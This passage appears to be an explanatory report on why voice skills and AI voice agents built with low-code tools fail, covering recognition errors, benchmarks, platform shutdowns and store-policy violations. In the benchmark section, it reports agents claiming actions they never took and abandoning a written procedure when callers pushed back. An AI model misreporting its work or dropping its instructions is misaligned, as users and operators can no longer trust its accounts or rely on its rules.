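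- **Knowledge base.** The builder uploads documents or adds links for the agent to draw on.
- **Voice.** The builder picks a voice from a library. ElevenLabs also lets builders create a new voice from a written description or use several voices in one conversation.
- **Evaluation criteria.** After each conversation, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent met the builder's goals.

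ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents* describes four models that run during a conversation. One turns speech into text, a language model of the builder's choice writes the reply, and a third turns the reply into speech. The fourth handles timing, including when the agent should start talking. Builders can adjust how the agent deals with pauses and interruptions, which would help if Rosa stopped to read the label on a bottle.

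The finished agent works on websites, in mobile apps and over the phone. Rosa could call it, but ElevenLabs does not list Alexa speakers among the places where it runs. The company says the platform is mainly for developers and enterprises, although the basic settings require no code.

Daniel would need more technical help to connect the agent to live data than to put a medication list in its knowledge base, which requires neither a server nor code. ElevenLabs' *Tools* warns builders not to rely on tools that run on the user's device for anything that must be true, because the user can send back any result. It recommends connecting to the builder's own server instead. ElevenLabs can also run a builder's code on its own computers, but someone still has to write it.

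A third option is to connect the agent to someone else's server through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Amazon also uses for Alexa+. ElevenLabs' *Model Context Protocol* makes the builder responsible for the server's security and behaviour, which few people without technical training could judge.

### Fixed steps and variable answers

Daniel can use either method without programming. VASH interprets his commands while he is recording and saves the result as fixed steps, whereas an instructed agent interprets his text again every time Rosa speaks.

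| | Recorded program | Instructed agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder provides | A demonstration and spoken commands | Instructions and reference files |
| What happens during use | The software repeats the recorded steps | A language model writes a new reply |
| What happens with an unexpected request | The program has no steps for it | The model may answer well, or make something up |
| What can change the result without an edit by the builder | A change to the website | A change of language model, or chance |

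A recorded program can still fail. Fischer and colleagues found that VASH could not type reliably into Google's search box because the page kept changing as it offered suggestions. Daniel also can't list every answer Rosa might hear, as he could with a question-and-answer template, because VASH takes the prices or temperatures from a website. But he knows which part of the page each one comes from.

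An instructed agent has no such list. If Rosa says "I think so" when it asks whether she has taken her tablet, it can ask a sensible follow-up question that Daniel never thought of. It can also tell her something that is not in his instructions or files. ElevenLabs' *Agent Testing* notes that an agent's output can vary between runs, even with the same conversation history and settings. So if Daniel asks about metformin once and gets the right answer, he learns that the agent can answer correctly, but he also needs to know how often it does.

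ElevenLabs lets builders run the same test several times and reports the share of passes. The dashboard shows green if every run passes, amber if at least 80% do, and red otherwise. It also groups the failures by cause. In one of the company's examples, an agent sent the caller to the right department in four runs and invented a support number in the fifth. Google Cloud has a similar option in its agent builder.

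A few runs can still miss a serious problem. If an agent gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose Daniel's agent gets the metformin question wrong one time in twenty:

| Number of runs | Chance that every run passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 15 | 46% |
| 20 | 36% |

Daniel would see a passing result after five runs about three times out of four, even though the agent was not safe to use. He would need 299 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Even at a 1% error rate, Rosa would get roughly eleven wrong answers a year if she asked three questions a day.

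Those calculations are also right only if the test is realistic and the marking is correct. Rosa may word her question differently from the test or ask it halfway through a conversation about something else, and the error rate may differ in each case. The marking can be wrong because ElevenLabs uses a language model to judge many of the answers.

A test result may also go out of date. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically switches GPTs that used that model to a similar one. *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that after the release of GPT-5.6, a custom GPT failed to reuse information from an outside service when answering the next message. One report does not prove that the new model caused the fault, but it illustrates why Daniel should repeat his tests after a model change, even if he has not edited anything.

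Some designs combine the two approaches. Daniel could keep Rosa's doses in a database and have ordinary code look them up, while the language model interpreted her questions and worded the replies. The dose would then come from the database, but the model could still pick the wrong medicine or misstate the dose in its reply. When an answer must be exact, the skill should speak a fixed sentence.

### What people can build for Alexa+

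Alexa+ for Builders, the preview programme that uses the Model Context Protocol, also combines fixed code with a language model. The builder needs a server that offers "tools", such as one for finding a hotel room and another for booking it. The builder's code determines what each tool does. Amazon says Alexa+ decides when to use a tool, sends the request to the server and turns the result into a reply.

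Amazon recommends setting up an add-on with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The builder installs a set of instructions, which Amazon calls the Add-on Agent Skill, and gives the coding agent the server's address. According to Amazon, the coding agent then does most of the work:

1. It connects to the server, finds out what tools it has and proposes a name for the add-on.
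2. It creates the project and writes the descriptions and example phrases for the builder to approve.
3. It collects the privacy policy, terms of use and images, and checks that everything is in order.
4. It uploads the add-on so that the builder can try it in a simulator.
5. After the builder has tested it, it submits the add-on to Amazon for certification.

This can spare the builder a lot of paperwork, but it only packages a service that already exists. The server must be reachable over the internet, support secure sign-in and answer in less than half a second. Unlike companies such as Priceline, Daniel does not already run such a service. A coding agent could probably write a small server for him too, but he would then have to keep it running and protect his mother's medical information. If he changed the server's tools, Alexa+ would not use the new versions until he uploaded the add-on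 again.

Ordinary users can build something simpler, called a routine, by talking to Alexa+. A routine links an event to an action. In Amazon's example, a coffee machine starts when the morning alarm goes off. Amazon says that customers now set up twice as many routines with Alexa+, but it does not report how often the routines do what people meant.

A routine does much less than a skill like Rosa's Medicines. It can start an action at the right moment, but it can't answer Rosa's questions about her tablets. Its advantage is that Alexa+ needs to interpret the request only once, before saving the event and the action. If Daniel asked for a spoken reminder at breakfast, he could check the time and wording straight away, and Rosa should hear the same sentence every morning.

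## Skills that mishear, misroute or stop working

A skill is reliable if it does what its builder meant when people say the things they really say. A breakfast reminder is easy to check because Daniel chooses the words. With Rosa's Medicines, Rosa chooses them, and she has never read his sample phrases. Her request passes through several stages before she hears an answer, and it can fail at any of them, as these invented examples show:

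| Where it fails | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Alexa gets the words wrong | "Metformin" becomes "met for men" |
| Choice of skill | Alexa opens another skill or answers by itself | Rosa leaves out the skill's name and hears general facts about metformin |
| Intent | The right skill answers the wrong question | "What's my metformin for this evening?" gets an explanation of what metformin does |
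| Slot value | The skill picks the wrong detail | Rosa asks about metformin and hears the times for metoprolol |
| Unhandled reply | Daniel prepared no answer | Rosa says "I think so", and the skill repeats its question |
| Back end | The code crashes, responds too slowly or has old data | The skill reads out last month's dose |
| Platform | A company changes or withdraws something the skill needs | The skill no longer opens |

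If the skill apologizes or stays silent, Rosa knows that she has no answer and can ring Daniel. If it reads out the times for metoprolol instead, in Alexa's usual voice, she may not notice anything wrong. A medicine skill that occasionally mixes up two drugs is therefore more dangerous than one that often fails to answer, even if it answers more questions correctly overall.

### Why the builder's own test passes

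Daniel will probably test the skill in a quiet room by saying the phrases he wrote, already knowing the skill's name and what it can do. His test will miss most of the failures in the table. He has two sample phrases for each intent, and Rosa may say something unlike either, such as "Is it time for my sugar tablet?" A professional can make the same mistake, but people trained in testing learn to try a program on others early.

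Experience does not always help, because a template can leave a rule unclear that the user needs to know. In Voicebot's 2018 article *Alexa Skill Blueprints Mean Everyone Can Have a Personal Alexa Skill*, the reviewer, a registered Alexa developer, made a family jokes skill that worked within minutes. He then filled in the question-and-answer template, which suggested that he could simply ask Alexa a question, but "Alexa, who is the best mom in the world?" got no answer. He had to say "Alexa, ask My Questions who is the best mom in the world." He had typed the question and answer correctly, but Alexa did not choose the skill without the extra phrase, and he found that the documentation did not make this clear.

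Amazon used to offer more help with finding such problems. According to its list of withdrawn features, in February 2023 it ended tools for checking speech recognition and for running sets of tests. In May 2023 it withdrew a service that detected conflicts between sample phrases. It has also dropped its suggestions for sample phrases and a tool for checking how well phrases match intents. In April 2026 it withdrew the skill quality coach, which gave each skill a score. Builders can still test a skill by hand in the developer console, but they have to think of the awkward phrases themselves.

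### What popular skills did with silence

Han and Yeh (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Skills by Design Guidelines Using an Automatic Voice Crawler*, examined how skills handle some of these situations. In late 2018, they collected replies from the ten most-reviewed Alexa skills in each of ten categories, using a program they wrote to talk to the skills in synthetic speech and transcribe the replies. They dropped six skills because of problems with account linking or permissions and checked the other 94 against eight of Amazon's design guidelines.

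| Guideline | Skills that followed it |
|---|---|
| Stay open after "open" and wait for the user | 100% |
| Stop when told to | 100% |
| Give help when asked | 86% |
| Prompt again if the user is silent | 79% |
| Vary the opening message | 36% |
| Remember earlier use | 29% |
| Reword the second prompt | 24% |
| Vary the goodbye | 20% |

The figures on silence matter most for reliability. If a user doesn't answer because they didn't understand the question, repeating it in the same words may not help. Amazon's own story skill handled this well. It first asked whether the user wanted to resume a story, and after a silence it explained that they could say "yes" to resume or "no" for the next one. The missing help messages are less worrying, because most of the 13 skills without one either played sounds or closed after a single answer.

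Han and Yeh also noticed problems that the eight guidelines did not cover. Many skills gave the same general apology for any request they could not understand. Han and Yeh suggest that a skill should explain what it heard and why that didn't fit, such as that "horse" is not a city name. Daniel could have his skill say, "I heard 'met for men', which isn't on your list. Which tablet do you mean?" In a worse case, a user reported that a word game sometimes misheard an answer and carried on regardless.

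The study sampled popular skills from all kinds of builders, so its percentages do not describe skills made with low-code tools. Skills that few people use may well do worse, but the study did not test any. Large companies can also build skills that handle errors poorly. Han and Yeh criticized the error handling in AccuWeather's skill, which had an average rating of 2.2 out of 5. A skill that follows the guidelines and has an excellent help message can still read out the wrong dose.

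### How small errors add up

A skill that handles most replies correctly can still fail in a large share of conversations. If each turn succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* turns in a conversation succeed is *p*ⁿ. With a 95% success rate per turn, a six-turn conversation has about a 74% chance of finishing without an error, so roughly one in four contains an error. The chance rises to 94% if the rate per turn is 99% and falls to 53% if it is 90%. These rates are hypothetical examples rather than measurements of any skill.

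Asking again can fix many of these failures. If the skill detected every failure and a second attempt also succeeded 95% of the time, each turn would succeed 99.75% of the time, and all six turns would succeed in about 98.5% of conversations. If it detected only half of the failures, that last figure would be about 85%. A skill cannot ask again about a mistake it has not detected, so it helps to read the medicine's name back to Rosa before giving the dose.

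In practice, turns are rarely independent. If a skill has trouble with one person's accent, that person will get errors repeatedly while others get hardly any. In an extreme case, the skill would always work for 95% of users and never for the other 5%. The average success rate per turn would still be 95%, and Daniel could find out which group Rosa was in only by having her try the skill.

### Two devices with one name

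When a skill controls lights, locks or other devices, Alexa also has to work out which device the user means. In *Why Am I Seeing Double?*, Ozmen, Sakaoglu and colleagues (2025) tested how Alexa and Google Home do this. Their software set up test homes with different numbers of devices, names and skills, played recorded commands to the real platforms and logged what reached each skill's back end.

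When two devices had the same name, Alexa sent the command only to the device added last, whereas Google Home sent it to every device with that name. An attacker could exploit this by adding a fake device, but users can also create duplicates themselves, for example by registering one Philips Hue light through both the Philips skill and Apple HomeKit. Alexa then sends commands only to the copy added last, and if that copy's skill has stopped working, the light may not respond even though the older connection still works.

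Large numbers of devices caused delays. Alexa and Google Home both give the user an error message if a skill has not responded within eight seconds. When a second skill added 200 devices of the same type to an Alexa account, a command to the first skill's device took almost 11 seconds to arrive. With 1,000 devices, Alexa took about a minute to send the first request, and Google Home sent none. An ordinary household will not have that many devices, so the delays matter mainly as a way to attack a skill.

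Ozmen and colleagues found no case where a platform changed the command itself, such as from "lock" to "unlock". But they used clear recordings, so the result does not show how often Alexa mishears a person.

In *ISY skill will soon no longer work at all on Alexa+*, a thread on the forum of Universal Devices, a maker of home-automation controllers, a user called BILJ describes what looks like an accidental case of duplicate names. BILJ had moved from an old version of the company's skill to a new one. In November 2025 Amazon shut down the interface that the old version needed. On Alexa+, commands that used the old device names then failed with a message that the skill was disabled, although the new skill was running. Names that BILJ had never used before worked, so the household had to say "turn on New Apple TV".

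BILJ suspected that Alexa had kept both copies of each name and preferred the older one. That would be the opposite of what Ozmen and colleagues found, and nobody in the thread could see Amazon's records to check. Another user worked around the duplicates by creating a group with the same name, but after they deleted the copies that seemed broken, "turn the kitchen lights on" worked only about four times in ten. Several people went back to the original Alexa, where their commands worked again.

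### Agents that follow written instructions

Instructed agents can invent answers and skip instructions, and researchers have measured both problems in customer-service agents.

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents, each given the same written instructions to act as Riley, a bank's card-support representative. Software played the callers in 3,300 calls, running each of 100 scenarios three times per agent. A language model then compared what each agent said with what it did in the bank's database. The agents handled 63% of the calls correctly. The agent built on ElevenLabs, the platform that Daniel could use from a dashboard, handled 67% correctly, and the best agent handled 71%. Calls that needed several linked steps had the lowest success rate, at 52%.

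Riley's instructions were to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When a caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents followed the procedure in 1 of 33 calls. When the caller was merely impatient, they followed it in 13 of 33. They handled all 33 calls correctly when someone posing as a branch manager tried to get past the security check. So an agent that follows one written rule under pressure may still break another. Daniel's instruction to send Rosa to the pharmacy about any medicine not on the list could fail in the same way if she replied, "Oh, just tell me."

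In 3,300 calls, Meyer and colleagues also found at least 27 cases in which an agent claimed something that the records did not support. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one. The number of cases is small, but a caller could not have detected the error by listening. In Rosa's case, an agent might say "I've noted that you've taken it" without saving anything.

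Agents also make mistakes when they answer without looking anything up. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested nine agents in typed conversations, so mishearing could not have caused their failures, and they completed between 55% and 70% of the tasks. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, answered 28% of opening questions without consulting any outside service and got fewer than half of those right. A medicine agent that answered from general knowledge instead of Daniel's list would make the same kind of mistake.

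Speech adds errors. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Three voice models released between December 2025 and February 2026 completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% when the simulated callers had varied accents, spoke over background noise and interrupted. Accents reduced performance the most on average, but the effect ranged from a 38% drop for xAI's model to almost none for Google's. The gap between text and speech is not due only to mishearing, because GPT-5 could take time to reason before it replied, while the voice models had to keep the conversation going.

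Voice agents are particularly weak at capturing exact details. According to *τ-Elicitation* (2026), the main obstacle in *τ-Voice* was confirming the caller's identity, which depends on capturing details such as names and email addresses. Getting such a detail wrong is the modern version of a wrong slot value. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviews a report on one agent that scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool but got the whole request right, including the details, only 33% of the time. For Rosa, this could mean an agent that correctly chooses "look up a dose" but then looks up the wrong drug.

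Newer voice agents have improved, but unevenly. *Joi-Bench-Task* (November 2026) tested five of them on conversations in which users made several requests and changed their minds. Three handled changed requests correctly 30% of the time or less. OpenAI's GPT Live 1.0 left out information in 3.5% of cases, while the other four did so in at least 23%. If Rosa says "metformin, no, the water tablet", her chance of a complete answer may depend heavily on which model Daniel has chosen.

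Conversations with several people remain difficult for voice agents. *μ-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents, and the best succeeded in about 65% of sessions in which it could use tools. Performance fell as the group grew. When the researchers separated the overlapping voices and labelled the speakers for one weaker model, it did much better but still failed in 69% of sessions, so overlapping speech and unidentified speakers were only part of the problem. This matters in a care home, where one resident may ask about a tablet while another is talking.

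Results also varied from one attempt to the next. *EVA-Bench* (2026) ran repeated trials on 12 voice systems and compared the share of tasks each completed at least once with the share it completed every time. The median gap across the systems was 44 percentage points.

Researchers and companies wrote the instructions for the agents in all these studies, so an agent made by a non-programmer might do worse on the same tasks. But looking up one tablet in a short list is much easier than replacing a bank card. Six of the eleven agents in *VAmoS Bench* also used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, and newer models may follow instructions better. The callers were mostly simulated. Negi and colleagues found that only 5 of 21 evaluations of what voice agents accomplish used real human speech. The results are good evidence of the kinds of mistake to look for, but they do not give an error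 rate for Rosa's Medicines.

### When a company withdraws the platform

A skill can also fail when neither its builder nor its user has changed anything. The largest example is Google's removal of Conversational Actions, its equivalent of custom Alexa skills. Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview* sets the shutdown for 13 June 2023. Some accounts give 2022 because Google announced the decision on 13 June that year. Google warned that some users would lose access from 7 June 2023. Builders could download their work until 13 July, but could not see it after that. Smart-home controls that used a different interface continued to work.

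Voiceflow stopped hosting Alexa skills on 30 October 2024. Its *Sunset Announcement* told customers that existing skills managed and deployed there "will no longer function". Alexa and people's speakers still worked, but the skills had lost their back ends. Voiceflow advised builders to move their skills directly to Alexa. Those who had chosen Voiceflow to avoid writing a back end had to learn to program, find a programmer or start again with another tool.

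Amazon has created the same difficulty by replacing two of its own options with ones that require more technical knowledge. In October 2022 it stopped supporting knowledge skills, a ready-made type for questions and answers, and it recommends custom skills instead. It has also withdrawn a no-code way of connecting Alexa to apps and websites, and directs builders to a version operated by typing commands.

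A company can withdraw its own skill too. Plex, which makes software for playing films and music, told users that its Alexa skill would stop working on 15 June 2026, citing low usage and shifting priorities.

Sometimes a platform keeps a skill but stops sending people to it. Ear Reality, a German audio company, won an Amazon contest for game skills in 2018. Its chief executive told Lowpass, in *Amazon's Alexa+ plans worry voice developers*, that Alexa used to open the company's skills when German users asked for an interactive audiobook, until Amazon changed something without warning and the same request opened Audible, which Amazon owns. On Alexa+, users don't have to name an add-on, so every builder depends on the assistant to choose which one to open.

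Reports conflict on how well older skills work with Alexa+. Amazon told Lowpass in 2025 that it would support "the vast majority of original Alexa skills that customers use" from the start. Amazon's *Access Your Skills with Alexa+* explains how to find a list of enabled "Original Alexa Skills" in the app. But Aiir, which provides skills for radio stations, told its clients during early access that there seemed to be no backwards compatibility. All three statements can be true if Amazon supports the popular skills and lists others that do not open properly. Builders can ask Amazon to consider a skill for Alexa+, but in the announcement Yoshitake promises only an evaluation, and Amazon is unlikely to prioritize a skill that only one family uses.

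Alexa+ may also be less dependable at jobs that the original Alexa did well. In an early test that 9to5Mac summarized, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose found that Alexa+ ignored requests to cancel an alarm and invented shopping recommendations. He judged it noticeably worse than the original at some basic tasks.

One new speaker can affect every speaker in a household. A contributor to the Universal Devices thread traced the warnings on their daughter's five Echo speakers to the only one that ran Alexa+. All five stopped giving the warning once that speaker went back to the original Alexa. If Daniel's sister adds an Alexa+ speaker to the account that Rosa uses, he should test the skill again on both the old kitchen speaker and the new one.

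When a skill stops working, the user may not be able to get help from the platform. Amazon's *Report Issues with a Skill* says that its customer service cannot resolve many problems with third-party skills and directs users to a feedback form in the Alexa app. Rosa would have to ring Daniel, but he could not restore a service that Amazon or Voiceflow had shut down, so she needs a printed list of her tablets beside the speaker.

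## Store rules that builders break by mistake

A skill can understand every word and still break Amazon's rules. If Daniel published Rosa's Medicines, he would have to follow 15 groups of content rules as well as separate privacy requirements. Breaking one of these rules is a policy violation. A software defect is different, because it means that the skill doesn't do what its builder intended. Either can leave users unharmed, and a skill with neither can still hurt someone, as these invented examples show:

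| Problem | Example | Why it is neither of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | A good quiz ends with "Please give us five stars" | The builder intended the request, and it costs players only a few seconds |
| Software defect | Daniel adds an intent for the pharmacy's opening hours but forgets the sample phrases, so it never runs | Store rules don't apply to a private skill, and Rosa can ring the pharmacy |
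| Harm | A skill plays rain sounds all night, and Rosa doesn't hear the smoke alarm | The skill does what she asked, and the rules allow it |

Studies of store rules mostly count violations, which researchers can identify by comparing a skill with a written rule. The totals don't show how many people were harmed.

### Rules that are easy to miss

Some rules are easy to break by mistake. Amazon's *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills*, last updated in May 2024, lets a skill ask for reviews but not for positive ones. It lists the ban on predicting gender under "Religion, ethnicity, and culture", where someone making a game for expectant parents is unlikely to look. Rosa's Medicines would probably fail Amazon's review, because Amazon generally rejects skills that give drug doses unless the builder is working with the manufacturer.

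Amazon's pages can also give different impressions of whether children's skills may collect personal information. Under its developer rules, Amazon rejects children's skills that collect any, but it tells parents that these skills can do so with verified parental consent.

In August 2022, Liao and colleagues tested how well their 34 developers knew the rules. All but one said they were at least somewhat aware that Amazon had policies. Only eight always read them before building a skill, and three never did. Each developer then looked at sample output from eight skills, five of which broke a rule:

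| What the example skill did | Developers who spotted the violation |
|---|---|
| Asked children for their birthday | 62% |
| Asked for a five-star rating | 38% |
| Offered to call emergency responders | 21% |
| Used "the birthday" as its invocation name | 15% |
| Offered to predict a baby's gender | 3% |

Overall, the developers found 28% of the violations and wrongly objected to 21% of the acceptable skills. These figures may somewhat understate how well they could tell the two apart, because they got credit only for identifying the right violation. The percentages are also rough, since the 3% is one person and the researchers had collected 1,568 email addresses to find these 34 volunteers. But the volunteers were experienced, and there is little reason to think a first-time builder like Daniel would do better.

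### How SkillScanner checks the code

Liao and colleagues built SkillScanner to find violations before a builder submits a skill. It uses static analysis, which means that it examines the code and settings without running them. If a skill asks "What is your name?", the check works like this:

1. **Find the question.** SkillScanner collects every sentence in the back-end code that the skill might speak. It picks out those in which "your" comes before a noun for personal data, such as "name" or "birthday".
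2. **Find the intent that receives the answer.** It searches the interaction model for a suitable slot and a sample phrase such as "my name is {name}". If either is missing, the skill can't capture the answer.
3. **Follow the data.** The intent leads to its handler in the back end. SkillScanner marks the name as personal data there and tracks it from one variable to the next, until the skill speaks it or saves it to a database. Programmers call this taint analysis.
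4. **Compare the code with the builder's declarations.** SkillScanner checks whether the skill has a privacy policy that mentions this data. It also checks whether the builder said yes when Amazon asked if the skill collects personal information.

The software does the same for data that a skill requests from the user's Alexa account, and reports any permission that the skill requests but never uses. Other checks cover invocation names, profanity, requests for five-star ratings, and some of the rules for children's and health skills. A scan takes 75 seconds on average. In a test on 100 skills that the researchers labelled by hand, 90% of the tool's warnings were correct, and it caught 87% of the problems.

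### What it found on GitHub

SkillScanner found 1,328 violations in 786 of the 2,451 open-source skills. Of the violations, 694 concerned privacy and another 281 were unacceptable invocation names. Over half of those names were a single word, such as "jokes".

The total includes defects as well as violations. Liao and colleagues label about 350 of the 1,328 as bugs or as a vulnerability, without linking them to a written rule. For example, 124 skills asked for personal data but had no slot for the answer, so a user who gave their name might hear "Sorry, I don't know that." The total also counts some skills more than once for closely related faults. For instance, a skill that asks for a name and saves it without a privacy policy counts once for asking and once for saving.

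The most common privacy problem was a missing privacy policy. Of the 321 skills that asked for personal data in conversation, 240 had no link to one. Of the 126 skills that collected data and whose builders had answered Amazon's question about data collection, 99 were wrongly declared as collecting none. Some of these builders may have been hiding something, but others may not have thought of a first name as personal information.

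Another 147 skills had a slot for personal data but no question that would lead a user to fill it. The slot might be left over from an earlier draft, but it still creates a risk because the builder can add the question after certification. A builder who adds "What's your name?" to sound friendlier could break the privacy rules without realizing it.

These figures describe code on GitHub, much of which was practice work. Liao and colleagues could match only 93 of the skills to published ones. Fourteen of those had a missing privacy policy or a bad invocation name on GitHub but not in the store, possibly because Amazon had rejected them at first. Four others reached the store with a violation. The study is therefore good evidence of the mistakes people make while building skills, but not of how common those mistakes are in the store. It also covers skills with code that someone wrote or copied,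 so a tool that writes the back end for the builder might lead to fewer or different mistakes.

### Mistakes copied from examples

In 67 of the skills, builders made the same mistake of using the help message "You can introduce yourself by telling me your name" without providing a privacy policy. Amazon's standard help message is different, so the builders probably copied this one from somewhere else. More than 50 skills included the sentence without the intent or slot needed to handle a name.

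Liao and colleagues used software that measures file similarity to group skills with matching code and the same violation. They then looked for a tutorial or template that the skills in each group could have copied. They attribute roughly a third of all violations to copying (32% in their summary and 38% in their detailed results). Copying accounted for 67% of the cases in which a skill asked for data but had no slot for it.

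Some of the faulty examples came from GitHub accounts that appear to be Amazon's own. Liao and colleagues found violations in 42 of these examples and traced 81 violations in 71 other skills back to them. In one account, only one of the 20 examples that needed a privacy policy had one. Some examples left out the settings field for the policy, so a builder who copied them would not see a blank to fill in.

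A builder who copies code from Amazon has good reason to think it follows Amazon's rules. When the researchers wrote to 83 builders about possible violations, six replied. Their explanations included not knowing about the policies and using a template without a privacy policy.

### Thousands of nearly identical skills

GitHub shows how mistakes spread between people who work with code. For low-code tools, the closest direct evidence comes from *SkillSim* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which looked for near-copies among 30,000 skills in Amazon's store. It compared recorded conversations between an automated testing tool and the skills, and measured similarity in three ways.

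SkillSim compares the overall text of two skills by splitting everything each one says into overlapping three-word sequences. It divides the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. "Ask me about cats today" and "Ask me about dogs today" share one sequence out of five, so their similarity is 20%. A score above 70% means that two skills say almost the same thing, which the researchers confirmed by reading sample pairs.

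The **key text** measure compares single words and gives more weight to rare ones. A fire-facts skill and a wolf-facts skill scored 40% on overall text but 72% on key text, because both mentioned the website of the platform used to build them.

SkillSim represents the structure of each skill's conversations as a tree. It describes each turn by its depth in the tree, how far the conversation can continue from there, the number of possible replies and the type of question. Two skills can match in structure even if one is about churches and the other is about football.

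Of the 30,000 skills, 25.9% had an overall text similarity above 70% with at least one other skill, 16.4% passed 70% on key text, and 11.1% passed it on both. In structure, 36% were more than 90% similar to another skill. Nearly half of the skills with a close text match had more than 50 such matches, which suggests that they came from a shared template.

A close match is not a violation. SnoCountry, for example, had more than 400 similar skills that reported snow conditions at different resorts, which seems a sensible use of a template. But when Guo and colleagues looked into the clusters of similar skills, they found 16 outside development platforms, which accounted for more than 9,000 skills, or over 30% of the sample. They name these tools and companies:

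| Platform | What Guo and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Blueprints (Amazon) | Over 900 skills with obvious signs of the tool |
| VoiceApps | More than 3,600 skills under two developer names |
| "getstoryline" (apparently Storyline), VoiceSkillsInc and Appbly | Among the platforms behind 2,090 skills that asked for five-star reviews |
| Witlingo | 51 news skills that asked for phone numbers without the required permission |
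| Voiceter Pro | 36 property skills that asked for postcodes and addresses without the required permission |

VoiceApps' templates could be very limited. InfoByVoice, one of its developer names, had 2,412 skills in the sample, which fell into just 19 groups when the researchers grouped skills that were at least 70% similar. Witlingo's case is more worrying for builders trying to choose a safe tool, because Amazon had recommended the platform.

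The requests for five-star reviews are the strongest sign that platforms spread violations. They appeared in at least 7% of the SkillSim sample, but SkillScanner found only one among its 2,451 GitHub skills. The comparison is imperfect because most of the GitHub skills were unpublished and had no ratings to improve. Still, when thousands of similar skills break the same rule, standard text is a more likely explanation than separate decisions by their builders.

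Guo and colleagues do not show that non-programmers break more rules than professionals. They give no violation rate for skills made without these platforms, and a platform's own staff may have built many of the skills they counted. Blueprints and VoiceApps, the clearest examples of tools for non-technical people, are not among the platforms they name for violations. They also argue that easy tools have filled the store with low-quality skills, partly because nearly a third had very short conversations, but a short conversation can suit a user like Rosa, who only wants one sentence about her metformin.

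### Privacy policies that don't match the data

A builder who does provide a privacy policy can still get it wrong, because it has to match the data that the skill requests. Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, in *SkillVet*, checked 1,758 skills from five English-speaking countries in July 2020. All of them requested data from users' Alexa accounts, such as an email address or a postcode. The researchers sorted the policies into three groups:

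| Match | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57% | An aircraft-tracking skill explains that it uses the device's address to find nearby planes |
| Partial | 18% | The policy mentions "personally identifiable information" but doesn't say which |
| Broken | 25% | The link is dead, or the policy says nothing about the data |

They also trained software to sort the policies, and it matched human judgement on 93% of 972 policies outside its training data. Only 2.3% of all the skills they collected requested this kind of data, and the 43% with a partial or broken match is a share of that small group.

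A reused privacy policy may not cover all the data a skill requests. Two developers linked to the same Amazon help page as their policy. The page covered one skill's request for the user's postcode, but only partly covered the other's request to read the user's lists. It's not clear whether reuse makes policies worse overall, because Edu and colleagues give conflicting figures for the 1,498 skills they studied that shared policies. They report a complete match for 29% in the text and 63% in a chart.

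They also searched skills' descriptions for signs of low-code tools such as VoiceApps, VoiceXP and Voiceflow, and found them in at least 7%, far below the 30% in the SkillSim sample. Searching descriptions probably misses many platform-built skills, and the two samples differed, so neither figure gives the true share for the whole store.

Some platform-built skills requested a lot of data for what they did. A VoiceXP skill that told users about a sales trainer required access to contact details such as a mobile number or an email address. *Measuring Alexa Skill Privacy Practices across Three Years* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2022) found 21 education skills that requested more than three kinds of data in 2021, 15 of them made by VoiceXP. All 15 requested the same four: mobile number, email address, full name and device address. This looks like a standard setup that nobody adjusted for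 each skill, though the study doesn't show who chose it.

In the same follow-up, the share of data-requesting skills whose policies had a partial or broken match was 47% in 2019, 51% in 2020 and 36% in 2021. The follow-up's 51% and the earlier study's 43% both describe July 2020, so small changes between years mean little. The fall to 36% is larger than the gap between the two studies, so it probably reflects a real improvement.

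A privacy policy can also become inadequate over time, even if the skill doesn't change. Of the 447 skills whose policies fully matched the data they asked for in 2019, 80 had policy links that no longer worked a year later. Others asked for more data but kept the old policy.

Reporting the problems helped only partly. In August 2020 the researchers began reporting skills to Amazon and to the developers they could contact. Almost a year later, 107 of the 246 skills with a broken match were still broken. Of the others, some now had a complete policy, some had stopped requesting data, and some had left the store.

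Even an accurate policy may not protect the user. Some skills ask people to sign in to an account on an outside website, where Amazon's permission system does not apply. Edu and colleagues tested sign-in on 70 skills, and 65 asked for personal data. A revision aid for school exams had permission to get the user's name and email address, but also asked for a home address at sign-in.

### When a recommendation becomes an advertisement

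The advertising rule is hard to follow because it depends on a skill's purpose. According to *Amazon Adds Further Restrictions to Alexa Skill Advertising* (2017), Amazon quietly added a restriction on advertising amid a rush of other Alexa news, then published a new version less than a month later to make it "clearer what's acceptable".

The current rule bans advertising in a skill's responses, notifications and reminders, with several exceptions for responses. For example, radio and podcast skills can play audio adverts, a skill can describe special offers if the user asks for them, and a skill designed to promote a product can promote it. A baker's bread-recipe skill might end with "Visit our shop on Mill Road." That sentence is probably allowed if the skill exists to promote the bakery but probably a violation if it is a general recipe skill, and the baker may not have considered the difference.

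*Analyzing Ad Prevalence, Characteristics, and Compliance in Alexa Skills* (2025) used a language model to look for advertising in 45,477 skills. It found adverts or promotional content in 13.58% of them and classed about 29% of the adverts as possible violations. Amazon paid the researchers a reward for reporting the problem.

The 13.58% is a rough estimate because the model detected adverts with 88.92% accuracy. If that accuracy held across the whole sample, the model would have misclassified about 5,000 skills, nearly as many as the roughly 6,200 in which it found advertising. Some of these errors would cancel out, but not necessarily all. The study also covers builders of every kind, not just beginners. Some of the adverts came from specialist voice agencies, including one that Amazon promoted.

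### Can correcting a template remove the mistake?

If a template can spread a mistake to thousands of skills, correcting the template might remove the mistake from all of them. That depends on whether the skills still use the template or have their own copies.

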